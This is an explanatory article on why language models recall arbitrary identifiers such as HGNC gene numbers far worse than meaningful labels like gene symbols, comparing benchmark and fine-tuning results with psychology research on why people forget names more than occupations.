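# Why language models misremember arbitrary identifiers more than meaningful content

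## What is an arbitrary identifier, and what does it mean for a model to misremember one?

An arbitrary identifier is a code or label that nobody can work out from the thing it names, such as a passport number or a library shelf number. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often get these labels wrong even when they describe the thing well. People similarly tend to remember that a man is a baker but forget that his name is Baker.

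A single human gene can have very different labels. Its official name is "tumor protein p53", its symbol is TP53 and its registry number is HGNC:11998. All three come from the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), a group at the University of Cambridge that names human genes. The gene encodes a protein that suppresses tumors. When a cell is under stress, the protein can halt cell division or trigger the cell's death, according to *TP53 tumor protein p53*, the gene's entry at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information.

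A reader who has only the gene's name can make a good guess at its symbol, TP53, by taking the initials of "tumor" and "protein" and keeping the 53. Bruford, Braschi and colleagues (2022) explain in *The importance of being the HGNC* that a gene's symbol is usually an acronym of its name. The guess is not certain, because P53 and TRP53 would be equally sensible abbreviations, and both are in use as unofficial symbols for the gene. But a reader could not work out the number 11998 from the name or from what the protein does. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) call a code like TP53 a lexicalized symbol and a code like HGNC:11998 an arbitrary identifier in *From memorization to generalization*. In their test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the right symbol for 98.7% of gene names and the right number for 8.5%.

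The number carries no meaning so that it can stay the same when a gene's symbol changes. Symbols describe genes, and descriptions go out of date. The gene MTOR had the approved symbol FRAP1 until 2009, and the committee changed the symbols of 27 genes because Microsoft Excel was turning entries such as MARCH1 into dates. Seal, Braschi and colleagues (2025), in *Genenames.org*, therefore advise databases to track genes by number. But because the number doesn't describe the gene, a model that misremembers it can't reconstruct it from what it knows about the gene.

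### How a model produces a label

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a few digits. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), DEEPSEEK splits into D, EEP, SEE and K. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(wₙ | w₁, w₂, … wₙ₋₁) in LMU's course notes, *Introduction to Large Language Models*. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

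The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. During training, a program goes through a huge amount of text, compares the model's predictions with the token that follows, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The model learns gene numbers through this process, not from a table that someone enters. Each time the training text contains TP53 next to HGNC:11998, that occurrence (one exposure) changes the parameters a little.

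Here, a model misremembers an identifier when it gives a wrong one in recall from weights. If a user asks for the registry number of the gene TP53 and supplies nothing else, the model has to recall the number from its weights. If the user also pastes the gene's database entry above the question, the model can copy the number from the entry, which is reading from context.

Models also make mistakes when reading from context, but for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The word was in the question, so memory had little to do with the failure. Tokenization probably contributed, because the model receives EEP as a single chunk rather than as three letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer of one.

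### Arbitrariness as the absence of a pattern

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones such as arithmetic. A model that has learned the rules of addition can do a sum that never appeared in its training text, but there is no rule for working out a stranger's birthday. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of pet photographs, which an algorithm can learn to label "cat" or "dog" but which no algorithm, however advanced, can learn to label with the pet's date of birth.

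Kalai and colleagues formalize this idea by giving each question c a set of possible answers, R_c, and choosing the correct one uniformly at random, independently of the answers to all other questions. The independence matters most, because it means that someone who has learned ten thousand birthdays is no better at guessing the next one.

Few real labels fit this definition perfectly, and it is more useful to think of a scale.

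| Label | Example | What narrows the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Registry number | HGNC:11998 | The format, and sometimes the order of issue |
| Birthday | September 30 | The calendar, which allows only 365 or 366 answers |
| Surname | Baker | The surnames of relatives; country and language |
| Partly structured code | C50, for breast cancer in the ICD-10 disease classification | The letter C, which marks cancers |
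| Mnemonic symbol | TP53 | The full name |
| Description | "suppresses tumors" | Whatever else one knows about the gene; many wordings are correct |

The scale mixes two separate properties, how closely an identifier follows a pattern and how many possible values it has. A birthday follows hardly any more of a pattern than a registry number does, but it has far fewer possible values.

### Counting the bits

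Information theory measures both properties in bits. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and choosing among N such options takes log₂(N) bits. A birthday among 365 days takes about 8.5 bits. Pericharla and colleagues count about 18,800 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of the abnormalities that doctors observe in disease, so one of its codes takes about 14.2 bits. A registry number among some 44,400 human genes takes about 15.4 bits. Each additional bit halves the chance of guessing correctly, which falls from 1 in 365 for the birthday to about 1 in 44,400 for the gene.

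When the options are not equally likely, a label takes −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the guesser assigns to it. A pattern lowers this number by making the right label more probable. If the name "tumor protein p53" leaves a reader with four symbols that seem equally likely, the right one takes 2 bits instead of 15.4.

Training uses the same measure. It minimizes the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual text. If the parameters hold no information about a particular birthday, the best a model can do is spread its probability evenly across the calendar, for a loss of 8.5 bits. Researchers can also use bits to compare the amount of information needed to store a label with a model's storage capacity.

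These figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that the guesser knows which codes exist. Codes in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes and their products do, have seven digits, as in GO:0001822 for "kidney development". Seven digits allow ten million combinations, or 23.3 bits. The figure drops to 15.4 bits only if the guesser knows which 43,303 codes the catalogue contains.

The other assumption is that the identifiers follow no pattern, which is not quite true of gene numbers. Among the examples that Seal and colleagues list, the low numbers follow the alphabetical order of the gene symbols: ADK (257), BACE1 (933), CHM (1940), DLAT (2896), DLD (2898), PTEN (9588) and XIST (12810). Two apparent exceptions fit the order under their earlier symbols. POPDC1 (1152) was once BVES, and MTOR (3942) was once FRAP1. Someone who noticed the order and knew the numbers for RNU4-2 (10193)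 and ULK1 (12558) could place TP53 between them, which would leave about 2,400 candidates, or 11.2 bits.

The order breaks down among higher numbers. The five members of the SMIM10 gene family have closely matching symbols, but their numbers are 34499, 34500, 41913, 49847 and 56768. How arbitrary a label is therefore depends on how many bits a guesser still lacks after using every available pattern.

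### What a wrong identifier looks like

A description can be partly wrong. An answer that gives the function of TP53 correctly but puts the gene on the wrong chromosome is still mostly right. A registry number is either right or wrong, because changing one digit can make it refer to something unrelated. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two Gene Ontology codes that differ in a single digit. GO:0060219 concerns the development of photoreceptor cells in the eye, and GO:0060519 concerns cell adhesion in the growing prostate. A small error matters less in a label with some structure. For example, a birthday that is a day off usually still falls in the right season.

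Longer numbers are harder to recall correctly because every token must be right. If a model gets each token of a three-token number right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole number right about 73% of the time.

A wrong identifier rarely looks wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday in day-month format, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". These are all valid dates, but all are wrong because his birthday is in autumn. A model can learn the date format from any date in its training text, but the birthday itself follows no pattern, so the model can learn it only from text about him. Researchers call such plausible but false statements hallucinations.

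Checking that a code exists doesn't help much either. When Bombieri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for Gene Ontology codes, only 7.6% of its wrong answers were invented codes. The rest were real codes for other concepts. For ICD-10, 30% of the wrong answers were invented, and the rest were real codes for other diseases.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, built a database called GPTKB by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for statements about one entity after another, so its contents are recalled from the model's weights. In an automated check of 1,000 random statements, 75.5% were true. GPTKB's entry *HGNC:12558* describes the gene TP53, with the correct position on chromosome 17 and the correct link to Li-Fraumeni syndrome, a hereditary cancer condition. But HGNC:12558 is the number of a different gene, ULK1, as NCBI's *ULK1 unc-51 like autophagy activating kinase 1* confirms. The entry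 even gives the gene's number as HGNC:11998, which contradicts its own heading. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake in GPTKB's *HGNC:12156*.

In GPTKB's *ULK1* entry, where the prompt was the gene rather than the number, GPT-4.1 correctly gave HGNC:12558, so the model did not lack the correct link altogether.

### Uneven exposure and the possible causes

Some things come up in text far more often than others. Mentions usually follow Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, in which the item at rank r receives roughly 1/r as many mentions as the top item. If mentions of 44,400 genes followed the law exactly, the most mentioned 1% would receive about 59% of all mentions, and the least mentioned half would share about 6%.

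Identifiers appear in text less often than the names of the things they identify, because authors often write the name and leave out the code. Pericharla and colleagues report that 40% to 50% of the codes in the Human Phenotype Ontology and the Gene Ontology never appear in the biomedical literature as annotations. In their sample of 600 genes, the average gene symbol had a count of 9,309 in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical articles, while the average HGNC number, which is a gene's registry number, had a count of 1.0. HGNC numbers are therefore both more arbitrary than gene symbols and thousands of times rarer, so we can't tell from a poor score alone whether arbitrariness or rarity caused it.

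Four possible causes lead to different predictions. If the number is harder to recall than the symbol because it follows no pattern, it should remain harder even when a model has seen both equally often. If the cause is too few exposures, equal exposure should close the gap. If the cause is a large set of plausible alternatives, errors should increase as the set grows, even when exposure stays the same. The fourth possibility is failed access, where training has stored the link in the parameters but the question does not elicit it. GPT-4.1's answers about ULK1 look like failed access, since the model produced the number from the gene but not the gene from the number, though they are also consistent with training having stored the link in only one direction.

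## Why do people forget names more easily than occupations?

To separate the effect of a word's arbitrariness on memory from that of its rarity, psychologists have taught people the same word as a surname or as an occupation. In 1987, McWeeny, Young, Hay and Ellis taught volunteers a surname and an occupation for each of 16 unfamiliar faces, such as a Mr. Porter who works as a cook. They then showed the faces alone and asked for both facts. Half of the surnames and half of the occupations were words that can be either, such as Baker and Cook. Half of the volunteers learned each of these words as a surname, and the other half learned it as an occupation.

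The volunteers recalled these words better as occupations than as names. The words were identical, so their length, sound and overall frequency in English can't account for the gap. Psychologists call the result the Baker/baker paradox. In *The cognitive psychology and neuroscience of naming people*, Brédart (2017) considers it probably the most solid evidence that names are harder to recall than ordinary nouns.

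### What people recall on its own

*On the Meaning of Personal Names* (Brennen, 2000) reports that when volunteers recalled only the name or only the occupation that went with a face, it was the occupation in the great majority of cases. Young, Hay and Ellis (1985) found the same pattern in daily life when they asked people to keep diaries of their failures to recognize others. Across more than 900 incidents, the diarists often knew a great deal about a person but could not produce the name. *I recognise your name but I can't remember your face* (Burton, Jenkins and Robertson, 2019) points out that they never recorded recalling a person's name without any other information about them.

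People recall an occupation without the name more often than a name without the occupation, partly because they recall occupations more often overall. Suppose that someone recalls 60% of occupations and 30% of names, and that the two are independent. They will then recall only the occupation for 42% of faces and only the name for 12%. This pattern alone therefore does not show that people have to retrieve the occupation before they can reach the name.

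Vittoria (1993), in *The Effects of Word Frequency on the Recall of Information*, compared people's answers with a chance figure of this kind. In this experiment, 33 students saw 16 faces and heard five facts about each man, such as that he was Richard from Boston, a teacher who liked football and had extension number 63. The students then saw the faces alone and wrote down what they remembered. They went through this five times, with these average results:

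| Kind of fact | Average number recalled, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Sport | 9.23 |
| Occupation | 9.22 |
| Home town | 7.12 |
| First name | 6.83 |
| Two-digit extension number | 2.14 |

In the first round, the students recalled at least one fact on 149 occasions, and on 22 of these they recalled only the name, the number or both. In the second round, this happened on 15 of 355 occasions. Both figures are lower than would be expected if the students recalled each fact independently, so recalling a name seems to go with recalling something more meaningful. But part of the shortfall may come from differences between students, because an attentive student tends to recall every kind of fact.

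When students recalled all five facts about a face, they wrote the name first in 181 of 225 cases. This also counts against the idea that people always recall the occupation first, although the students may have started with the name out of habit, since people usually introduce someone by name.

The extension numbers are the closest thing in these experiments to a registry number, and students recalled only about 13% of them, against 43% of the names. The difference in recall between names and numbers was larger than the difference between occupations and names. Vittoria also varied how common the words were. Students recalled on average 3.75 of the eight common names and 3.08 of the eight rare ones, so rarity also reduced recall, but they still remembered far more of the rare names than of the numbers.

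### Names and made-up words

*Why is it difficult to put names to faces?* (Cohen, 1990) examined whether names in particular are hard to recall or whether anything without meaning is. Cohen showed people 12 unfamiliar faces, each with a name, an occupation and a possession. In one experiment, half of the possessions were real objects and half were made-up words. People recalled names no better than the made-up possessions, and worse than the real possessions or the occupations.

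In another experiment Cohen made up some of the occupations as well, so that a man might be called Baker and work as a "ryman". When the name had a meaning and the occupation had none, names were no longer harder to recall than occupations. People normally recalled the occupation before the name, but here they first recalled whichever item had a meaning.

This makes the 1987 experiment puzzling, because Baker is a meaningful word there too. According to Vittoria, Cohen's explanation is that people avoid using the meaning. If they thought of bread on hearing that Mr. Baker is a lawyer, they would confusingly picture a man with two jobs. Most people named Baker don't bake, so ignoring the meaning is a sensible habit. So a label that is a real word is not much easier to remember unless the learner connects the word's meaning with the person.

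Cohen argues that people forget names more easily because names lack links to other knowledge. Someone who learns that a man is a baker can picture ovens, flour and early mornings, and any of these may later help them recall the word. The surname brings to mind only other people called Baker. Brédart's examples include the dancer Josephine Baker, the trumpeter Chet Baker and the drummer Ginger Baker, who don't form a category with useful features in common.

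Brédart adds that calling names arbitrary can be misleading, since ordinary nouns are arbitrary too. Nothing about making bread requires the word "baker", and French speakers say "boulanger". But the noun gives information about the person, unlike a surname. A registry number is arbitrary in the same way as a surname.

### Tip-of-the-tongue states and the single connection

Burke, MacKay, Worthley and Wade (1991) offered a different explanation, which starts from tip-of-the-tongue states, when a person is sure they know a word but can't produce it for the moment. They model memory as a network of nodes that pass activation to one another. When someone sees an object, the nodes for facts about it become active, and each sends activation directly to the node for the word. The word node then activates the nodes for its syllables and sounds. If the connection from one fact to the word is weak,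 the connections from other facts can make up for it.

The route to a person's name has an extra step. Suppose you know a Welshman of 28 who sells bread in London and plays bass in a band. The nodes for all these facts connect to a single node that stands for him, and only that node connects to his name. If that connection is weak, no other route can compensate, so you can know exactly who he is and still be unable to say his name. Connections weaken with disuse and with age, so under this model, names a person hasn't used lately should cause the most trouble, especially for older people.

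James (2006) tested the prediction about age with famous people whom both younger and older adults knew well. The older adults had more tip-of-the-tongue states than the younger adults for the names, but no more difficulty with the professions. Experiments with cues also support the model. *Aging Effects on Phonological and Semantic Priming in the Tip-of-the-Tongue* (2020) reports that people had fewer of these states for names after encountering a similar-sounding word. This fits the idea that the name is in memory but its sounds are not activated enough. In Scientific American's *Explaining Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences*, Burke similarly says that people have the idea and know they have a word for it but can't retrieve its sounds.

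An older explanation is that another word comes to mind and blocks the right one. If so, a related name should make recall harder, but in the same 2020 experiments cues with a related meaning also reduced tip-of-the-tongue states. Other studies do find interference. For instance, people take longer to produce an actor's name if the actor has played a character with a famous name. Brédart suggests that timing may explain the conflict. A related name tends to interfere when it appears with the face or just before it, and tends to help when unrelated items come in between. Brédart presents this as a working hypothesis that needs further tests.

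Tip-of-the-tongue states are a clear case of failed access, because the name often comes back later without any new learning. People can also recognize names that they struggle to recall. Burton and colleagues showed 24 students 40 unfamiliar faces with names, then asked them to pick out the faces and names they had seen. The students judged 85% of names correctly but only 73% of faces, even when the photograph was the same. However, a student can recognize a name from the list without knowing whose it was. When people can't name a face they recently learned, they may be missing the link between the face and the name.

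### Names at the edge of a network

Bruce and Young (1986) proposed an influential model in which people identify a face in a fixed order. They first recognize the face as familiar, then recall facts about the person, and only then can they recall the name. Burton and Bruce (1992) replaced the fixed order with a network in which names are hard to recall because they are unique.

In their network, a familiar face activates a node for the person, which activates everything the observer knows about that person, including the name. Activation also flows backwards, so the node for "teacher" activates the nodes of other teachers the observer knows, and these send activation back to "teacher". The name connects to only one person, so it gets no extra activation from others. Facts and names also compete, because each active item in the pool they share suppresses the others.

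If names compete with other facts in this way, people should be slower to name celebrities they know more about, because each fact adds a rival to the name. Brédart, Valentine and colleagues (1995), in *An interactive activation model of face naming*, found that people were instead faster to name celebrities about whom they knew many facts. They proposed a revised network with one pool for names and a separate pool for each type of fact. In computer simulations, this network reproduced both the earlier findings and the new one.

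In *Putting names to faces*, Carson, Burton and Bruce (2000) tested whether names are hard to recall because they are unique to one person. They gave participants a person's name, a fact unique to that person and a fact that several people shared, then gave them a surprise recall test. In three experiments, participants recalled the shared facts most often, the unique facts less often and the names least often. Uniqueness therefore accounts for some of the difficulty, but names are harder to recall than other facts that are just as unique.

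Carson and colleagues also gave participants extra practice at naming a set of faces, but the participants still sorted the faces by occupation faster than by name. Much more practice can reverse the order. Calderwood and Burton (2006) tested 24 students who watched about two hours of the sitcom *Friends* a week. According to The Psychologist, these fans named the main characters faster than they gave the characters' occupations. This result contradicts the idea that people always recall facts about a person before the name. It also shows how much the usual difficulty of names depends on how rarely people use most of them.

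### Too many possible names

In 1993, Brennen proposed another explanation, that a partly remembered name is hard to complete because so many sounds are plausible as names. If someone said that a man worked as a "dreaner", you would think you had misheard, but a man called Mr. Dreaner would not surprise you. A country that begins with "Denm" must be Denmark, but a surname that begins that way could be Denman, Denmark or something you have never heard. People meet new surnames all their lives but rarely come across a new country or a new metal.

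Ramscar, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *The 'universal' structure of name grammars*, measured this kind of uncertainty in bits. They compared the names of 440 members of the US Congress with those of 431 members of a Chinese political conference. A full name carried almost the same information in both groups, 8.78 and 8.75 bits. But the Chinese names began with a family name from a small set. That first name carried 5.84 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 60 equally likely options. The American names began with a given name, which carried 7.39 bits, equivalent to about 170 options. An English speaker therefore faces more uncertainty at the start of a name than a Chinese speaker does.

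Ramscar and colleagues also trained a simple computer model of reading on the mix of American first names from 1910, 1960 and 2010. As the variety of names grew, the model recognized the same set of names more slowly. The simulation tested reading rather than recall, and Brédart wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet tested Brennen's hypothesis with people. Brennen's hypothesis is the least tested of the explanations, but it resembles one possible cause of error in language models, which is a large set of plausible alternatives.

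A related difficulty is that a person usually has only one correct name. Someone who can't think of "jeans" can say "trousers", but a surname has no such substitute. Brédart tested this in 1993 with photographs of actors in well-known roles, such as Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones, and accepted the name of either the actor or the character. Participants got stuck less often on these faces than on equally familiar actors whose characters' names they didn't know. Hanley (2011) instead compared people and objects that were equally familiar and had no alternative names. Participants got stuck about equally often on both.

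Name length also affects recall. Hanley and Chapman (2008) found that people failed to recall famous three-word names, such as Martin Luther King, more often than equally familiar two-word names.

The lack of substitutes and the number of words cannot fully explain the Baker/baker result, because the surname and the occupation were the same single word. These factors probably make names harder to remember in daily life, in addition to whatever caused the gap in the laboratory.

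### Names that describe the person

Some names describe the person, much as gene symbols such as TP53 describe the gene. These names offer the most direct test of Cohen's idea. If names are hard to remember because they carry no information about the person, descriptive names should be easier.

In *Descriptiveness and proper name retrieval*, Brédart and Valentine (1998) found that people got stuck more often when naming cartoon and comic-strip characters with arbitrary names than those with descriptive ones. Arbitrary names that were also ordinary words were as hard to recall as those that were not, which supports Cohen's view that a name's meaning helps only when it applies to the person.

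Fogler and James (2007) found a similar result with characters whose names describe them, such as Snow White, and characters whose names don't, such as Charlie Brown. In a 2010 study with Crandall, they taught people names for new characters. People learned names that described a visible feature, such as Lengthy for a giraffe, more easily than names that described a personality, such as Classy, or names that described nothing. The visible feature was in the picture during the test, so a person who had half forgotten the giraffe's name could look at its neck and make a good guess.

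Results from children in Hungary were more mixed. Reszegi and Kenyhercz (2024), in *The universality of Baker-baker paradox*, tested pupils aged 9 and 10 with ten photographs. The names were Hungarian surnames that are also occupations, such as Pék ("baker"). Ten children learned only names and ten others learned only occupations, along with each person's hobby. The first group recalled 25% of the names, and the second recalled 68% of the occupations. A third group of ten learned both and recalled 18% of the names and 36% of the occupations, a difference the researchers did not find statistically significant.

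The experiment followed Terry's 1994 design but had a different outcome. When Terry's participants learned only names or only occupations, they recalled 77% of the names and 82% of the occupations, which is no reliable difference. A clear gap appeared only when the same people learned both, and recalled 60% of the names and 82.5% of the occupations. Terry's results suggest that people have trouble with names mainly when something more interesting draws their attention away. The Hungarian children had trouble with names even without that distraction, but the groups were too small to put much weight on the contrast.

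Reszegi and Kenyhercz also tried surnames that describe appearance, such as Kopasz ("bald") and Göndör ("curly"). Children who learned only names that fitted the photographs recalled 54% of them, and children who learned only names that didn't fit recalled 44%. Children who learned both kinds recalled 28% of the fitting names and 30% of the others. Neither difference was reliable. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence against an effect of description, but it fits Brennen's observation that people soon stop noticing what names mean. Kopasz is an ordinary surname in Hungary, so a child may not think of baldness on hearing it, whereas the description in "Snow White" is easy to notice.

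Cohen's experiments and the cartoon studies together make missing links the best supported explanation of the Baker/baker result. A descriptive name may be easier to recall because it has several connections to what people know about the character, so these studies don't rule out the single connection as an explanation.

### Nonsense syllables and running times

Evidence that meaningful material is easier to memorize long predates the research on names. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who founded the experimental study of memory, published experiments on himself in 1885. He memorized lists of nonsense syllables such as MEZ and VOK to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results. A list of seven took one reading, a list of 12 took about 17, and a list of 36 took about 55. He also learned stanzas of Byron's *Don Juan*, each about 80 syllables long. A stanza took fewer than ten readings, roughly a tenth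 of the effort he estimated for the same number of nonsense syllables.

The Psychonomic Society's *Building knowledge requires bricks, not sand* explains that even nonsense syllables draw on some knowledge. A reader sees MEZ as three letters rather than 11 lines. The psychologist George Miller called such familiar units chunks, and argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven of them in mind at once, almost regardless of how many bits of information each one carries.

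Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) showed how far a person can raise this limit for arbitrary numbers. A student with an ordinary memory could at first repeat about seven random digits after hearing them read aloud at one per second. The student practiced for about an hour a day, several days a week, for more than a year and a half. After about 230 hours, the student could repeat 79 digits.

The student was a keen runner and turned groups of digits into running times. The sequence 3492, for example, became 3 minutes and 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some digits that didn't work as times became ages or dates. The student then arranged these groups into larger ones, and so remembered where each belonged. When the experimenters chose sequences that could not be running times, the student's performance fell almost to its original level. After three months of practice with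 digits, the student could still repeat only about six consonants.

Recoding a number connects it with something familiar, which gives the learner a way to recall it. It doesn't make the number more predictable, since four random digits take 13.3 bits whether or not they resemble a mile time. Memory champions do something similar with faces. In *Super-Memorizers Are Not Super-Recognizers*, two trained memorizers learned more names for faces than untrained people did, and reported using other details to build associations.

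People also learn arbitrary links more easily when the parts are familiar. Reder, Liu, Keinath and Popov taught 64 Chinese characters to people who knew no Chinese, and showed half of the characters 20 times as often as the others. The participants then learned to associate new pairs of characters with English words. They found this easier when the pairs consisted of the frequent characters, although the translations were equally arbitrary for both kinds of pair.

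### When more facts slow recall

Knowing more facts about a person or place can make each fact slower to recognize. Anderson (1974) asked people to memorize sentences that placed a person somewhere, such as "A hippie is in the park." Some people and places appeared in only one sentence, and others in two or three. Participants then read sentences and judged as quickly as possible whether they had studied them. They took about 1.1 seconds when the person and the place had each appeared once, and about 1.2 seconds when each had appeared twice. Psychologists call this slowing the fan effect, because the links to the facts spread out from the person like a fan.

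In Anderson's explanation, a person's node has a limited amount of activation to share among its links. Anderson and Reder (1999) give the strength of each link as S − ln(n), where S is a constant and n is the number of equally likely facts attached to the person. Going from one fact to two lowers the strength by 0.69, and going from two to three lowers it by a further 0.41. The total drop, ln(n), is proportional to the number of bits needed to pick out one of the n facts.

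Knowing more about something does not always slow recall. If it did, experts would be slow to recall facts about their own subject, and people would be slowest to name the celebrities they know best. Smith, Adams and Schorr (1978) found that additional facts about a person no longer slowed people's judgments when the facts belonged to a single theme, such as christening a ship. Reder and Anderson (1980) found that the slowing returned when participants had to distinguish the facts they had studied from other statements on the same theme. Related knowledge helps when a general impression is enough, but it is less useful for picking out one exact item from similar ones, which is what recalling a code requires.

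### Fast and slow learning

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed complementary learning systems theory to explain why the brain appears to learn in two ways. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores a single experience quickly. It uses distinct patterns of activity even for similar experiences, so a new memory doesn't overwrite an old one. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns for similar things. This overlap lets it pick up regularities, so someone who knows robins and sparrows can expect a new bird to have feathers and lay eggs.

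The overlap is also why the neocortex has to learn slowly. Part of the evidence comes from artificial neural networks, which include language models, though language models may not forget as people do. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on sums containing the number 1, then on sums containing the number 2. While learning the new sums, the network lost most of the old ones, because both depended on the same connections.

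McClelland and colleagues showed the same danger in a network that had learned about birds and fish. When they trained it only on the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly, it learned quickly but lost much of what it had learned about other animals. When they mixed the penguin with the earlier examples, it learned more slowly but lost little. According to the theory, the hippocampus holds a new memory and replays it, partly during sleep, so that the neocortex can learn it gradually alongside older knowledge.

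Later experiments showed that the slow system can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge. Tse and colleagues (2007) trained rats for several weeks to find six flavors of food at six places in an arena. Once the rats knew the layout, they learned two new flavor-place pairs in a single trial. They still remembered the new pairs after the experimenters destroyed the hippocampus two days later. McClelland (2013) reproduced this result in a neural network. The network learned a new animal quickly and with little interference when it resembled familiar ones, because this required only small changes to the connections. An animal that didn't fit the pattern of the familiar ones took longer to learn.

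The theory alone doesn't predict the Baker/baker result. A face reveals neither a man's surname nor his occupation, so the fast system has to store a one-off association in both cases. But the occupation connects to knowledge the slow system already has about what bakers do and where they work. A surname offers hardly any regularity to build on, so the slow system can absorb it only through repetition, which fans of *Friends* get every week.

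## Do language models recall identifiers worse than meaningful facts?

The gene experiment by Pericharla and colleagues is the closest equivalent to a Baker/baker test for language models, because every gene has both a symbol that evokes its name and a number that doesn't. They gave GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) the full names of genes and asked for either the symbol or the number. They ran the same test on terms from the Gene Ontology (GO) and the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which have only arbitrary codes. They also reversed each task, giving the label and asking for the name.

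For each catalogue, they ranked its labels by how often each appears in biomedical articles, divided the ranking into 20 equal groups and drew 30 labels at random from each group. This gave 600 labels, ranging from common to rare. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene name to symbol | 79.5% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
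| Symbol to gene name | 45.8% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Gene name to HGNC number | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| HGNC number to gene name | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GO term to code | 1.0% | 13.5% | 33.3% |
| GO code to term | 0.2% | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| HPO term to code | 0.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| HPO code to term | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All three models did far better with gene symbols than with gene numbers. The smallest got four out of five symbols right but none of the numbers. Larger models did better at nearly everything.

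This comparison is less controlled than the 1987 experiment, which used the same words as surnames and occupations. Gene symbols are far more common in print than gene numbers, so rarity could account for some or all of the gap. A model can also partly work out a symbol from the gene's name, so the symbol score measures both memory and good guessing, while the number score measures almost only memory.

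The models also did worse when they had to recall a name from its label. Models often learn a link in only one direction, a failure known as the reversal curse. Exact-match scoring may have added to the difference, because a name can be several words long and the scoring counted close paraphrases as wrong.

### Teaching a model the missing labels

Pericharla and colleagues then tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B the labels by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. For each task they took 600 pairs, such as gene names with their numbers, and wrote each pair as a question in five different wordings. They trained on the resulting 3,000 examples for 20 epochs, or full passes, so each pair appeared 100 times. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Each run cost about $0.65.

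They tested the model on the 600 pairs they had trained it on and on 600 they had withheld. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after fine-tuning.

| Task | Trained pairs | Withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gene name to symbol | 79.5% → 98.8% | 83.5% → 87.4% |
| Symbol to gene name | 45.8% → 96.0% | 48.9% → 69.9% |
| GO term to code | 1.0% → 43.7% | 1.6% → 1.5% |
| HPO term to code | 0.5% → 21.2% | 0.2% → 0.4% |
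| Gene name to HGNC number | 0.0% → 1.2% | 0.0% → 0.5% |

The withheld pairs show whether practice with some labels helps with others. The model learned more than 40% of the GO codes it practiced but got no better at the withheld ones, as one would expect of labels that follow no pattern. Practice with gene symbols did help with withheld genes, especially from symbol to name, where the score rose by 21 percentage points.

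The model may have learned how the naming committee abbreviates, or fine-tuning may have helped it recall links it had already learned, since Llama's original training data probably included many of the withheld symbols. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Fine-tuning also made some answers worse. From name to symbol, 8.2% of the withheld genes changed from wrong to right, while 4.3% changed from right to wrong.

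Recall varied widely among the arbitrary codes, which is harder to explain. The model was shown each GO code and each gene number 100 times, and picking one item from either catalogue takes about 15.4 bits. Yet it learned 43.7% of the GO codes and only 1.2% of the gene numbers. Neither arbitrariness nor the number of alternatives explains that difference. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning works best on links a model has already encountered, and the GO codes their model learned were more common in the literature than those it didn't learn.

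A model of this size may still be able to store gene numbers, despite the near-total failure. The researchers tried only one group of training settings, and stronger or longer training might have worked better.

The researchers also looked for a connection between names and labels in the embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B. Embeddings are lists of 4,096 numbers that the model uses to represent text, and texts that it treats as similar tend to have similar embeddings. For each pair, the researchers measured how much closer the name's embedding was to that of its own label than to those of other labels. Gene names were closer to their own symbols than to other symbols, but no closer to their own HGNC numbers than to other HGNC numbers. GO and HPO terms were also no closer to their own codes than to other codes.

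Pericharla and colleagues take this as a sign that symbols, unlike numbers, carry meaning for the model, though they call the difference modest. Shared spelling may explain part of it. "Tumor protein p53" and TP53 both contain a P and a 53, so their embeddings might be similar even if the model had learned nothing about the gene.

### Codes for diseases, organs and everything else

Models also score low on identifiers other than gene numbers. In the earlier study, Bombieri and colleagues asked four models for the codes of nearly 100,000 concepts. The concepts came from the Gene Ontology, the ICD-10 disease classification, Uberon (a catalogue of anatomy across species), and 30,000 entries in Wikidata, a general database that anyone can edit. The models were Pythia-12B from 2023, the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 2024.

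| Catalogue | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% | 37.5% |
| Gene Ontology | 0.7% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| Uberon | 0.0% | 0.03% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
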